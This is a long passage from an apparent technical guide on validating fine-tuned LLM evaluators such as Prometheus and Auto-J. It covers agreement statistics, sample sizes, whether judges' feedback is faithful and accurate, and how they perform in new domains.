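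Measured agreement also depends on the choice of correlation coefficient. For GPT-4 on FLASK, Ye and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.732. For the same scores, Spearman's coefficient, which compares ranks, is 0.680, and Kendall's, which is based on counting pairs ranked in the same order, is 0.541.

When an evaluator's output is unreadable, researchers can count it as an error, repeat the query, or fill in a score. *BoRP* gave M-Prometheus a 3 whenever its score was missing. This had little effect because M-Prometheus failed in fewer than 0.5% of cases, but it can greatly affect the results for a general model that often breaks the format.

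### Correcting for chance

Suppose 95 of 100 responses are acceptable and an evaluator accepts all 100. It agrees with people 95% of the time without having judged anything. Scott's π corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance,

π = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

To get *p*ₑ, we average the two judges' shares for each label, square the averages and add them up. Here the average share of "acceptable" is 97.5%, so *p*ₑ is 0.975² + 0.025² = 0.951, and π is −0.03.

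In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had 13 judge models mark answers to trivia questions as correct or incorrect. People find this task easy, and their verdicts matched the majority 98.5% of the time. Llama-3-8B agreed with people on more than 80% of the answers, but its π was only 0.59. Some judges that agreed with people on over 90% of the answers still gave a model a total score more than 10 points away from the score people gave it.

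Chance correction can also give a good judge a low score when one label is very rare. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, translated responses into five languages and checked whether judges kept the same verdict. When judging whether a response was a refusal, the model Command-A was consistent 99.89% of the time for questions about regulated advice and automated decisions, but its chance-corrected alpha was 0.00. For questions about violence and other overt harms, its consistency was 95.97% and its alpha was 0.91. The first set contained almost no refusals, so a single changed verdict could sharply lower alpha, and the test couldn't show whether Command-A recognises a refusal. Adding more examples of the rare label would fix this, but switching to another statistic would not.

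### Single responses and whole systems

Auto-J's ratings correlated with GPT-4's at 0.57 for single responses but at 0.96 when averaged for each of the 53 models that Li and colleagues ranked. Neither correlation measures how well Auto-J agrees with people.

Averaging over many prompts cancels random errors, so the second figure can be high even if the first is very low. Suppose real differences between models make up 5% of the variance in both sets of scores, and the other 95% is unrelated noise. The correlation for single responses is then 0.05. Averaging over 800 prompts shrinks the noise to 0.95/800 = 0.0012, and the correlation between the models' averages is

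0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0012) = 0.98.

Thakur and colleagues found something similar in practice when they checked only whether the reference answer appeared in the response. This check had a π of 0.64, but it ranked nine models almost exactly as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. The models differed widely in size and ability, so they were fairly easy to rank.

A high correlation between averages is therefore good evidence that an evaluator can rank very different models. It is weak evidence that the evaluator can choose between two versions of the same model, because their averages may differ by less than its bias towards one of them. It is even weaker evidence that the evaluator can filter or reward single responses, whose scores are used without averaging.

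### A recent test of open judges against people

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two general open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with nine human raters on 300 responses scored from 0 to 100. Neither model had special training as an evaluator.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
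| 95% interval for the correlation | 0.145 to 0.405 | 0.178 to 0.491 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average score minus people's average | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Both judges almost always gave the same scores on repeated runs, but they agreed poorly with people. Much of Llama's error is leniency. Subtracting 23 points from its scores could reduce that error, but the correlation would still be 0.275.

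The raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, so they evidently saw clear differences between the responses. A lack of good answers therefore doesn't seem to explain the low correlations, even though all the responses came from a tiny GPT-2 model. Such close agreement is unusual for open-ended text, and the experiment should be repeated with other raters and a stronger model's answers. The intervals in the table are probably too narrow, because Tiwari treated the 300 responses as independent when they were three answers to each of 100 questions.

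### Validating an evaluator before use

The library from the previous section could test Prometheus on its chatbot's replies as follows.

1. Decide what the scores are for and what result would be good enough. If the library will hold back every reply that scores below 4, it should mainly measure how often Prometheus and the staff put a reply on the same side of that line.
2. Collect 400 real replies to 400 different requests. If bad replies are rare, add some more and report the results for them separately.
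3. Have two staff members score every reply independently, without seeing Prometheus's scores. Their agreement with each other gives Prometheus's result a human comparison. They should settle any disagreements before anyone looks at the evaluator's output.
4. Use 100 replies to adjust the rubric and the cut-off, and keep the other 300 for the test.
5. Run Prometheus with the same rubric, type of reference answer and sampling settings that it will have in use, and count unreadable outputs as failures.
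6. Report the agreement rate at the cut-off with its chance-corrected value, the correlation, and the average difference from the staff's scores. Report wrongly accepted and wrongly held-back replies separately, since one mistake may be much worse than the other.

The number of replies determines how precise the result can be. For an agreement rate *p* and a margin of error *d*, the library needs

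*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

If the expected agreement is 75%, a margin of 5 points requires 289 replies and a margin of 3 points requires 801. The table shows the 95% intervals around two typical results.

| Items | Agreement of 75% | Correlation of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 62% to 88% | 0.37 to 0.76 |
| 200 | 69% to 81% | 0.50 to 0.68 |
| 400 | 71% to 79% | 0.53 to 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 72% to 78% | 0.56 to 0.64 |

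These figures assume that each item is independent. If each prompt has *m* responses and errors on the same prompt correlate at ρ, the effective number of items is the actual number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With three responses per prompt and a ρ of 0.3, 300 responses are equivalent to about 188 independent ones. Adding new prompts with one response each therefore gives more precise estimates than adding the same number of responses to existing prompts.

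Comparing two evaluators takes more data, even if both judge the same items, because only the items that exactly one of them gets right affect the comparison. If those are 20% of the total and the real difference is 5 percentage points, the library needs about 630 items for an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take over 15,000 items, so if the evaluators are that close, the library should choose the cheaper one.

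Suppose the library requires 75% agreement and Prometheus gets 79% on the 300 test replies. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74.4% to 83.6%, so the library can't be confident that the true rate is above 75%. With about 400 test replies, the same 79% agreement would have been enough to exclude 75%. The library should choose the number of replies before looking at any scores, because adding replies until the evaluator passes makes it more likely to pass by chance.

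## Checking that the feedback supports the score

An evaluator can match people's scores and still write bad feedback. This matters when someone uses the feedback to revise a response or dispute a score, or trains another model on it. Checking feedback involves four separate questions, and an evaluator can do well on one and badly on the others:

- Does the feedback imply the score?
- Did the feedback influence the score?
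- Is the feedback true of the response?
- Does the feedback give the reasons that people would give?

### The salmon example

The grilled-salmon recipe from Li and colleagues, which Auto-J rated 5 out of 10, shows how the answers to these questions can differ. Auto-J's criticisms of the recipe include these three:

| Criticism | Check against the response |
|---|---|
| It leaves out the cooking time | False, since it gives a time for each side |
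| The times it gives are vague | Debatable, since recipes often give a range, and at odds with the criticism above |
| It doesn't explain how to tell when the fish is done | False, since it mentions flaking with a fork |

Someone who read only these criticisms would expect a middling or low rating, which fits the score well enough. A check for conflicts between feedback and score would therefore find nothing wrong, even though the feedback contradicts itself when Auto-J complains of missing times and then quotes them.

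The criticisms may have lowered the rating, since Auto-J wrote them first. But the models it ranked all averaged close to 5, so it might have given this response a 5 whatever it had written. To find out, a user could delete the two false criticisms and have Auto-J rate the response again.

Auto-J's feedback covers the topics a novice cook would care about, but it is factually wrong on both. A check that only compared its topics with those in a cook's own critique would probably still pass it.

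### Does the feedback imply the score?

The usual test is to give the feedback and the verdict to a second model, called an auditor. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to audit judge models' verdicts on whether a response met a criterion. The auditor received the response, the criterion, the explanation and the verdict, and checked whether the explanation supported the verdict. For a verdict of "true", the explanation had to support every part of the criterion, but for "false" it only had to identify one missing or incorrect part. Explanations too vague to support either verdict counted as inconsistent. For scores from 0 to 10, the auditor allowed small differences between the explanation and the score.

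The researchers compared formats in eight settings, which combined two policies, two judges and two subject areas. In seven of them, explanations written after the verdict were more consistent with it than explanations written before it. True/false verdicts were more consistent with their explanations than scores were, also in seven of the eight. Consistency dropped substantially when the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, handled all the criteria in one call.

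Explanations are more consistent with verdicts when the judge model writes the verdict first, because it can then produce reasons that fit. If it explains first, it has to draw the right conclusion from its own text. But an explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced it, so high consistency is not evidence that the judge used its reasons.

A consistency rate also needs a baseline. Suppose an auditor accepts 90% of an evaluator's pairs of feedback and score. The user then shuffles the scores, so that each piece of feedback gets the score of some other response, and the auditor still accepts 80%. This could easily happen with Auto-J, whose ratings are mostly close together. The evaluator has then achieved only

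(0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 50%

of the possible improvement over chance.

Prometheus needs a further precaution because its training feedback ends by stating the overall score. An auditor could simply compare that number with the score the model gives. It is better to delete the sentence stating the score, hide the score itself, and have the auditor predict it from the remaining feedback and the rubric.

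Mikhailov and colleagues tested the rationales in PRIMEAPE in a similar way. They used an entailment classifier, a model that estimates whether one text follows from another, to work out which verdict each rationale implied. On rationales written by people, the implied verdict matched the writer's choice 81% to 88% of the time in six languages but only 56% of the time in Yoruba, so the researchers left Yoruba out of this analysis.

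When a judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, 65.8% of its rationales still implied the judge's own verdict. Across all verdicts, right and wrong, the share that implied the judge's verdict ranged from 60.1% for Llama-3.1-8B to 86.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three of the twelve judges were below 65.8%. With phrases like "Response A is better" masked, 59.0% of the rationales for wrong verdicts still implied the judge's choice, so the result doesn't depend entirely on such wording.

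Human readers also read 390 of the judges' rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without seeing the instructions or responses. When the judge was wrong, the readers recovered its verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct verdict from 2%. The classifier's figures on the same rationales were 70% and 14%, so it had understated how often rationales support wrong verdicts. Discarding judgments with inconsistent feedback will therefore remove some confused output but leave most of the wrong verdicts.

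Explanations sometimes contradict the verdict outright. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five general models whether programs met their written requirements. Each model answered yes or no and then explained its answer, and GPT-4o checked whether the two agreed. On the largest of three test sets, with roughly 1,000 programs, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 141 explanations that contradicted its verdict or were too unclear to support it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave 60 and GPT-4o gave 10. Also asking for a corrected program raised the count to 89 for Claude and 17 for GPT-4o but lowered it to 97 for Gemini.

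The direction of the contradictions between verdict and explanation also differed by model. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, the verdict rejected a program and the explanation then gave reasons why the program was correct. In 88% of Gemini's, the verdict accepted a program and the explanation then described a defect. Gemini's kind is more dangerous in a system that uses only the verdict, because the system accepts a program despite a possible bug that the judge described. An audit should therefore report the direction of contradictions as well as their number. It may also be worth having a person review these cases, since an explanation written after the verdict may identify something the verdict missed.

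### Did the feedback influence the score?

An open evaluator makes this easy to test because the user can edit its feedback and let it continue from there. Let *x* be the input and *v* the feedback. The user reads the probability of each score *k* after the feedback and computes the average

*m*(*v*) = Σ *k* × *p*(*k* | *x*, *v*), summed over *k* = 1 to 5.

The influence of an edit that turns *v* into *v*′ is *m*(*v*) − *m*(*v*′). The user first removes any sentence that states the score, because changing "the overall score is 3" to "4" would only show that the evaluator can copy a number. Several edits are useful, and the figures here are invented:

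| Feedback | An evaluator that uses its feedback | An evaluator that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Paraphrased | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Cut after the first sentence | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Main criticism deleted | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Replaced with praise from another judgment | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The paraphrase shows how much the score changes when the meaning stays the same. For the evaluator in the middle column, the main criticism lowers the response's score by about 0.8 points. The evaluator in the right column bases its score on the response, and its feedback doesn't affect the score.

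A larger effect on the score isn't always better. An evaluator that raises a poor response's score from 3.1 to 4.6 because someone inserted unearned praise into the feedback will probably also base scores on its own mistaken feedback. Ideally, deleting a true criticism would change the score a lot and inserting a false one would change it little. The evaluator would need to keep checking its feedback against the response as it chooses the score.

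The ablations of Prometheus and Auto-J removed the feedback before training, so they don't show whether the released models' scores depend on it. Prometheus might score well when trained without feedback and still rely on feedback when it has some. Editing the released models' feedback would answer the question and requires no training.

Feedback that determines the score may still omit the underlying cause. Suppose an evaluator writes more favorable feedback because a label says a famous model wrote the response, and that feedback leads to a higher score. The editing test would show that the feedback mattered, but a reader wouldn't learn about the label's effect. To detect it, the user has to change other parts of the input, such as the label, while keeping the response fixed.

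Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, ran this kind of test on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most of their experiments used two summaries, written by the same model, that had the same content in different words. The researchers labeled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older extraction program. After the judge gave a verdict and an explanation, they swapped the labels but left the summaries unchanged. The verdict changed in 75% to 85% of cases.

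Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency hardly helped, since 76% to 82% of verdicts still changed. A stricter procedure reduced this to 5% to 22%. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the text that supported them. It then had to base its scores only on these notes, which it could not edit.

Part of this improvement may come from ties. With no labels, judges using the locked notes called 82% to 94% of pairs ties, while judges using the ordinary prompt almost never did. A tie is the right answer for two equivalent summaries, but a judge that nearly always declares a tie has few verdicts to change. The procedure needs a test on pairs that differ in quality, where declaring too many ties would be wrong.

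Tapwal and colleagues also report that when the verdict stayed the same, explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. These numbers don't fit the paper's formula, (1 − cosine) / 2. Under that formula, unrelated texts would usually score about 0.5, and a score of 0.78 requires a cosine of −0.56, which is implausible for two explanations of the same summaries. The changes of 0.08 to 0.28 in the paper's experiments with longer or more confident wording are much more believable. The finding about changed verdicts doesn't depend on this measure.

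Prometheus writes its feedback and then its score in one pass, with the whole input still available, so it can base the score on things the feedback leaves out. A user could check whether the feedback supports the score by giving the feedback and the rubric to a second model and asking it for a score without showing it the response. If the second model's scores are about as accurate as Prometheus's own, the feedback contains most of the information needed for scoring.

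### Is the feedback true of the response?

The first step is to split the feedback into separate claims. "The explanation is clear but never defines chloroplasts" contains two, an opinion about clarity and an easily checked claim that a definition is missing. An auditor or a person marks each checkable claim as true or false and cites the passage that supports the decision. Checking some claims, such as whether a symptom is typical of a disease, requires a source outside the response.

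Claims that something is missing need special care. Both of Auto-J's clear errors about the salmon are such claims. An auditor can verify a quotation by finding it, but it has to read the whole response to verify an absence, and it may miss what the evaluator missed. It helps to ask the auditor to look for the supposedly missing content, such as any passage that says when the fish is done.

Programs with known bugs give a more objective test. Jin and Chen took cases where a model had correctly rejected a buggy program and compared its explanation with the recorded bug. The explanations described the right symptom, such as incorrect output, in 91% to 100% of cases, but named the right type of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and test set.

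Neither figure measures the truth of the explanations very well. "Incorrect output" describes most bugs, so a model can name the right symptom without understanding the program. The bug types overlap, so a correct explanation can count as a mismatch. In the paper's example, a program should count the digits of a number by removing them until nothing is left, but it stops when the remaining number is 12. The explanation identifies this faulty condition and says that the number has to reach 0, which is enough for a programmer to fix the bug. It counts as a mismatch because it calls the problem missing logic, while the benchmark classifies it as a wrong value. The real accuracy of the explanations probably lies between the two sets of figures.

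Correct programs give a clearer result, because any reason for rejecting one should be false. Jin and Chen collected 4,190 such reasons. In 48.2%, the model claimed the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an example where it would fail. In another 14.1%, it invented a requirement, and in 13.2% it claimed there was a boundary error, such as using "less than" where "less than or equal to" was needed. A few of these criticisms may be fair, since a written requirement can reasonably be read in more than one way. But most are false, even though they may be fully consistent with the verdict.

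Criticism of code can also be tested directly. When a model rejected a program and proposed a correction, Jin and Chen ran both versions. If the original passed the tests and the correction changed nothing or made things worse, they overturned the rejection. On one test set, this cut the average share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%, with only a small rise in faulty programs accepted. However, the method relies partly on the benchmark's own tests, and a model's opinion is less needed when good tests are available.

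A user can apply the idea of known faults to ordinary text by removing one necessary fact from a response that experts consider complete, then running the evaluator on both versions. Good feedback identifies the missing fact in the damaged version and reports no gap in the original. The original is needed because an evaluator that always reports missing detail would seem to find every gap if tested only on damaged responses.

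### Does the feedback give people's reasons?

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared models' reasons with those of expert annotators who had explained their preferences. GPT-5 split each human explanation into separate points, and the researchers kept cases with three to seven. The judge listed five reasons before its verdict, and another model matched the two lists. Each of the judge's reasons could match only one human point, so a broad remark could not count several times. For each case,

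rationale consistency = matched points / human points,

with partial credit for partial matches. The final figure is the average over all cases.

In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a game called "Tips", with a limit of 100 and the message that playing in advance relieves stress. The annotator preferred response B because response A left out the name, used hashtags and went over 100 characters, but noted that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, so a test of verdicts alone would have given both full marks. In its feedback, the larger model, o3, identified A's missing name and excess length as well as B's omission, and scored 3 out of 4. The smaller o3-mini praised B's emoji and a heading that promised under 100 characters, without checking the length, and scored 0.

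The best of 19 models had an average rationale consistency of about 0.4. The measure gives no credit for a valid reason that the annotator didn't mention and no penalty for a false one, so this score doesn't mean that 60% of the model's reasons were wrong. Models can give only five reasons, so when the annotator lists seven, the highest possible score is 5/7, or 0.71. Two careful people would also list somewhat different points, so a second person's score on the same cases would be the best guide to how low 0.4 is. Comparing models is more useful. For example, o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3 despite similar accuracy.

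Wang and colleagues then trained a judge by reinforcement learning with two different rewards. One depended only on the verdict. The other multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched human reasons, so a correct verdict with unrelated reasons received no reward.

| Training | Same kind of data as training | Creative writing, other annotators |
|---|---|---|
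| None | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Reward for the verdict | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 |

When rewarded only for its verdicts, the judge learned to choose well, but its reasons got worse. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The combined reward almost eliminated such reasons and greatly improved rationale consistency. On creative writing, the improvement was only about 0.01, though the combined reward did prevent the decline there.

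This is a concern for evaluators such as J1, whose main training recipe rewards only the verdict. Prometheus and Auto-J learned by imitation, so their training didn't discourage careful reasons in the same way. But they imitated GPT-4's reasons, and even faithful copies of those could differ from the reasons people would give.

PRIMEAPE offers some evidence that a rationale's coverage of human reasons is a better sign of a correct verdict than its coherence. Mikhailov and colleagues used their classifier to estimate coverage, meaning how much of the annotator's reasoning followed from the judge's rationale. Coverage was 36% to 39% when the verdict agreed with the human label and 21% to 23% when it didn't. Coverage and coherence also ranked the judges differently. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best coverage, but seven other judges wrote rationales that implied their own verdicts more often. Users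 can't apply the coverage check to every new judgment because it requires reasons that people have already written.

### Which feedback people prefer

The evidence on Prometheus's and Auto-J's feedback comes mainly from asking people which of two pieces of feedback they prefer. Kim and colleagues showed annotators feedback from two evaluators on the same response and asked which was better. The annotators preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time and to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 79.6%.

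The lead over GPT-4 is uncertain. Nine annotators worked in three groups, one for each pair of evaluators, on 45 items. Each group of three therefore made at most 135 comparisons, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 67% around the 58.6% figure. The true interval is wider because three opinions on the same item aren't independent. The result is still impressive for a 13-billion-parameter student, but it doesn't show that people generally prefer its feedback to its teacher's.

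The annotators said they rejected GPT-4's feedback mainly because it was too general or abstract, and Prometheus's mainly because it was overly critical. Kim and colleagues suggest that training a model only to evaluate makes it look for improvements. The training data may also have made Prometheus more critical, because it had equal numbers of responses at each score from 1 to 5, so four-fifths of the feedback had to justify a score below the maximum.

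Annotators could choose from six reasons for rejecting feedback: it was inconsistent with its score, unrelated to the rubric, irrelevant to the response, too general, too optimistic or too critical. They had no option to say it was false. People may reject false feedback for one of the six reasons, but they may also miss the error. In the photosynthesis example from the same study, the annotators judged the two pieces of feedback equal, although GPT-4's praised analogies that weren't in the response. Specific feedback also contains more claims that can be wrong, so preferring it to general feedback could favor the less accurate evaluator.

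Li and colleagues built a larger test for Auto-J, with 232 responses, four from each of the 58 scenarios. Evaluators had to write critiques that identified each response's shortcomings. GPT-4 and four graduate students, following the same instructions, then compared Auto-J's critiques with those of other models, including Llama-2-Chat-13B, the model Auto-J was trained from. Li and colleagues list more specific critiques as one of Auto-J's advantages.

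They took the response people liked less from each pair, or a random one if the two had tied. This makes sense for testing whether a model can find faults, but it reveals little about needless criticism, because most of the responses probably had real faults. Complete and correct answers would better test whether Auto-J invents problems, as it did with the salmon.

### Auditing a fine-tuned evaluator

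The consistency audits, the label swaps and the code-review tests all used general models with instructions for judging, so it is hard to predict how a distilled evaluator would do on them. Its training feedback was mostly written to fit a known score, so it may be very good at making feedback and score agree. It may also have learned the form of expert criticism without the knowledge to apply it correctly. The salmon example looks like a case of this, but one example can't show how common such errors are.

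The library that tested Prometheus's scores could check the model's feedback with a much smaller sample of 100 chatbot replies. The sample would include 40 replies that the library's staff consider faultless and 20 from which someone has removed one necessary fact. The staff would write down their own main reasons for each score before reading any feedback.

1. Remove the stated score from each piece of feedback and ask someone who hasn't seen the reply to predict the score from the feedback and rubric. Compare the result with the same predictions after shuffling the scores.
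2. Mark every checkable claim in the feedback as true or false. Report false criticisms of the faultless replies separately, along with the share of removed facts that the feedback noticed.
3. Compare the feedback with the staff's reasons, counting points that match, points that Prometheus missed and points that it got wrong.
4. Delete or paraphrase the main criticism in each piece of feedback and let Prometheus score the reply again.

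If the library finds no false criticism of any of the 40 faultless replies, the true rate could still be as high as 7%, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of finding none (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05). To lower that limit to 1%, the library would need about 300 faultless replies.

Which results matter depends on how the library uses the feedback. If staff only sort replies by score, feedback that doesn't influence the score does little harm. If they send the feedback to whoever maintains the chatbot, false claims are the most serious problem, because someone may waste time adding renewal instructions that were already there.

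## Using the evaluator in a new domain

The library from the earlier sections could change its evaluator's work in five ways. It might write a new rubric, get questions it has never had before, switch its chatbot to a stronger model, take on a new subject such as copyright law, or start serving readers who write in Portuguese. These changes don't all reduce the evaluator's accuracy by the same amount, and a single figure for performance outside the training data usually combines the effects of several.

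### What is in the drop from 0.86 to 0.47

Scores from the 13-billion-parameter Prometheus correlated with GPT-4's at 0.86 on Feedback Bench but only at about 0.47 on Vicuna Bench, MT Bench and FLASK. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the shorter instructions in these tests, but the responses and the source of the reference scores also changed.

If the evaluator does worse in a new domain, new rubrics are probably not the cause, because Prometheus did about equally well on Feedback Bench's seen and unseen rubrics (0.861 and 0.860). But GPT-4 wrote both parts in the same way, so a rubric in a very different style could still lower its performance.

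The drop also understates how well the training transferred, because Llama-2-Chat-13B, the model Prometheus started from, does much worse on the outside tests too.

| Test | Llama-2-Chat-13B | Prometheus-13B | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench, new rubrics | 0.450 | 0.860 | 0.410 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.211 | 0.466 | 0.255 |
| MT Bench | −0.020 | 0.473 | 0.493 |
| FLASK | 0.265 | 0.467 | 0.202 |

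Prometheus gained an average of 0.317 on the three outside tests, about three-quarters of its gain on Feedback Bench, so most of what it learned carried over. But 0.47 is still too low for a user who needs reliable scores for single responses.

### Conversations, invented facts and toxic messages

Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuned evaluators do badly in formats they never learned. They also tested the evaluators on new kinds of material, starting with conversations of several turns, although the evaluators had trained on single exchanges. JudgeLM was right 48.7% of the time, Auto-J 51.7%, Prometheus 53.2% and PandaLM 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4.

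It isn't clear that fine-tuning caused this gap. In Kim and colleagues' test on human judgments from MT Bench, Prometheus agreed with people 57.7% of the time, compared with 63.9% for GPT-4 and 52.3% for Llama-2-Chat-13B without this fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improved agreement in that test, and GPT-4 was probably ahead because it was a much stronger model.

The second group of tests covered single aspects of quality. The evaluators had to detect hallucinations (invented claims) or toxic messages, or pick the safer of two responses. Huang and colleagues ran Auto-J and Prometheus with their ordinary prompts and with prompts adapted to the task. Where a test needed a yes or no, they searched for the best cut-off to convert the evaluators' scores. The arrows run from the ordinary prompt to the adapted one.

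| Accuracy | Auto-J (13B) | Prometheus (7B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-1106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination in answers | 59.6% → 58.3% | 48.9% → 47.9% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Hallucination in summaries | 53.5% → 53.1% | 46.6% → 44.5% | 62.6% | 72.0% |
| Hallucination in dialogue | 64.5% → 63.1% | 53.4% → 51.0% | 72.1% | 84.5% |
| Toxic messages | 87.7% → 87.4% | 81.2% → 77.1% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Safer of two responses | 71.8% → 86.9% | | 95.5% | 98.8% |

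Huang and colleagues conclude from the small changes that both evaluators had lost their general ability to understand instructions. In the last row, however, the adapted prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy by 15 points. Auto-J's small changes in the other rows are also less surprising given that its developers left the criteria out of its input during training.

The result is a bigger problem for Prometheus because it is meant to apply the user's rubric. It did slightly worse on all four tests when the prompt named the right aspect. But on the hallucination tests it was close to chance with either prompt, and a 7-billion-parameter model that hasn't learned a fact can't spot a false version of it, however clear the instructions are. Toxicity takes less knowledge to judge, so the four-point fall there is better evidence that Prometheus wasn't using the criterion.

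Adding two to four worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy from 82.4% to 68.6% on its own test and from 68.2% to 41.1% on PandaLM's. The paper contrasts this with large gains for proprietary models, but in its own results GPT-4's accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 64.9% on PandaLM's test. Because worked examples hurt both kinds of judge here, the experiment provides little evidence about fine-tuning in particular.

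### Better base models

Prometheus 2 did much better on the same outside tests. The figures here are correlations with GPT-4-1106, so those for the first Prometheus differ slightly from the ones above.

| Evaluator | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus (13B) | 0.492 | 0.404 | 0.462 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, untrained | 0.566 | 0.551 | 0.483 |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | 0.685 | 0.665 | 0.659 |

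Without any evaluator training, Mixtral beat the first Prometheus on all three outside tests. Training it as an evaluator raised its scores by 0.11 to 0.18. The gap between the Feedback Bench score and the average score on the outside tests shrank from about 0.41 for the first Prometheus to 0.23 for Prometheus 2.

The gains on human preferences were less even. Training raised Mixtral's accuracy from 77.4% to 85.5% on HHH Alignment and from 73.5% to 80.0% on Auto-J's test pairs, where Auto-J itself gets 76.6%. On MT Bench it rose only from 71.4% to 72.0%. Kim and colleagues warn that their eight datasets may not be enough to establish how well the evaluator generalises. Most of the datasets consist of ordinary requests to an English-speaking chatbot, so they provide little evidence of how well it would judge answers about law or in Portuguese.

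### New questions and stronger responses

The shelf-life study by Singh and colleagues tests the effects of new questions and stronger responses separately, whereas most tests change both at once. They used competition-style mathematics problems and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Several models each answered every question 20 times. On the mathematics problems, the models fell into a weaker group, which was right 17% to 26% of the time, and a stronger group, which was right 42% to 50%. The stronger models were generally newer, so they stand in for future releases.

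Singh and colleagues then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, which kept differences in style small. GPT-4o wrote several judgments of each pair, and the researchers trained three base models on these judgments by imitation, by DPO, and by both at once. A verdict counted as correct only if it was right with the two answers shown in either order, so random guessing scores 25%.

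The table shows one of the nine combinations for mathematics, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral trained with both methods. "Seen" questions appeared in training, but with different answers.

| Test pairs | Untrained | Trained on weaker models' answers | Trained on stronger models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen questions, weaker answers | 41.0% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| Seen questions, stronger answers | 37.7% | 71.9% | 81.3% |
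| New questions, weaker answers | 40.8% | 71.4% | 68.5% |
| New questions, stronger answers | 38.0% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

The mathematics evaluators were less accurate on new questions than on the ones they had trained on. When tested on the kind of answers they had trained on, their accuracy fell in 17 of 18 cases, by 4.9 points on average. The untrained models did about as well on both sets of questions, so the new ones weren't harder. The trained evaluators had probably memorised something about the old questions, such as their final answers. That helps someone who will reuse a fixed set of questions for years, but a test on those questions would mislead anyone who expects new ones.

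The effect of stronger responses is harder to interpret. Evaluators trained on weaker models' answers lost 3.6 points on average when they judged stronger models' answers to new questions. But the untrained models lost 3.5 points, so most of this drop may be because strong models' mistakes are harder to find.

The retraining results are better evidence that an evaluator becomes outdated as the answers it judges improve. On stronger answers, evaluators trained on such answers beat those trained on weaker, older ones by 4.1 points on average, and by as much as 7.6. On the older answers, they did only 1.1 points worse. A team that has moved its chatbot to a new model therefore has good reason to retrain its evaluator, though in the table even the outdated evaluator is 27 points better than the untrained model.

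On MMLU-Pro the changes were smaller. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points on stronger answers, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points.

Singh and colleagues also tried a cheaper update, giving an evaluator already trained with DPO on weaker answers another round of training on stronger ones. They write that this nearly removed the advantage of training from scratch for two of the three models, but in their raw scores the gap is about four points for all three. On new questions with stronger answers, the extra round gained 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, while training from scratch gained 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. It would be sensible to compare both methods before choosing the cheaper one.

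### Subjects where one answer is right

People can usually tell which of two emails is friendlier, but judging a proof or a program takes knowledge of the subject. An evaluator may lack that knowledge even if it writes excellent feedback on emails. An earlier example shows the same danger in medicine, with its confident remark that vision loss is not typical of sickle-cell disease.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* to test this ability. They took difficult questions with known answers, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. Of the 350 pairs, 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding. Each judge reads every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong, so a judge that always chooses the first response gets 0%.

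Many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing. The test may be especially hard for GPT-4o because it wrote the wrong answers. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that reward models scored 59% to 64% and that fine-tuning improved Llama 3.1 8B by 14%. Training can therefore help on hard subjects, but Tan and colleagues argue that the usual data for fine-tuned judges has too few difficult examples to improve their reasoning. The Preference Collection has this problem because most of its pairs are easy.

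A benchmark with few examples in a subject also gives only a rough estimate of accuracy in that subject. With 42 coding pairs, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

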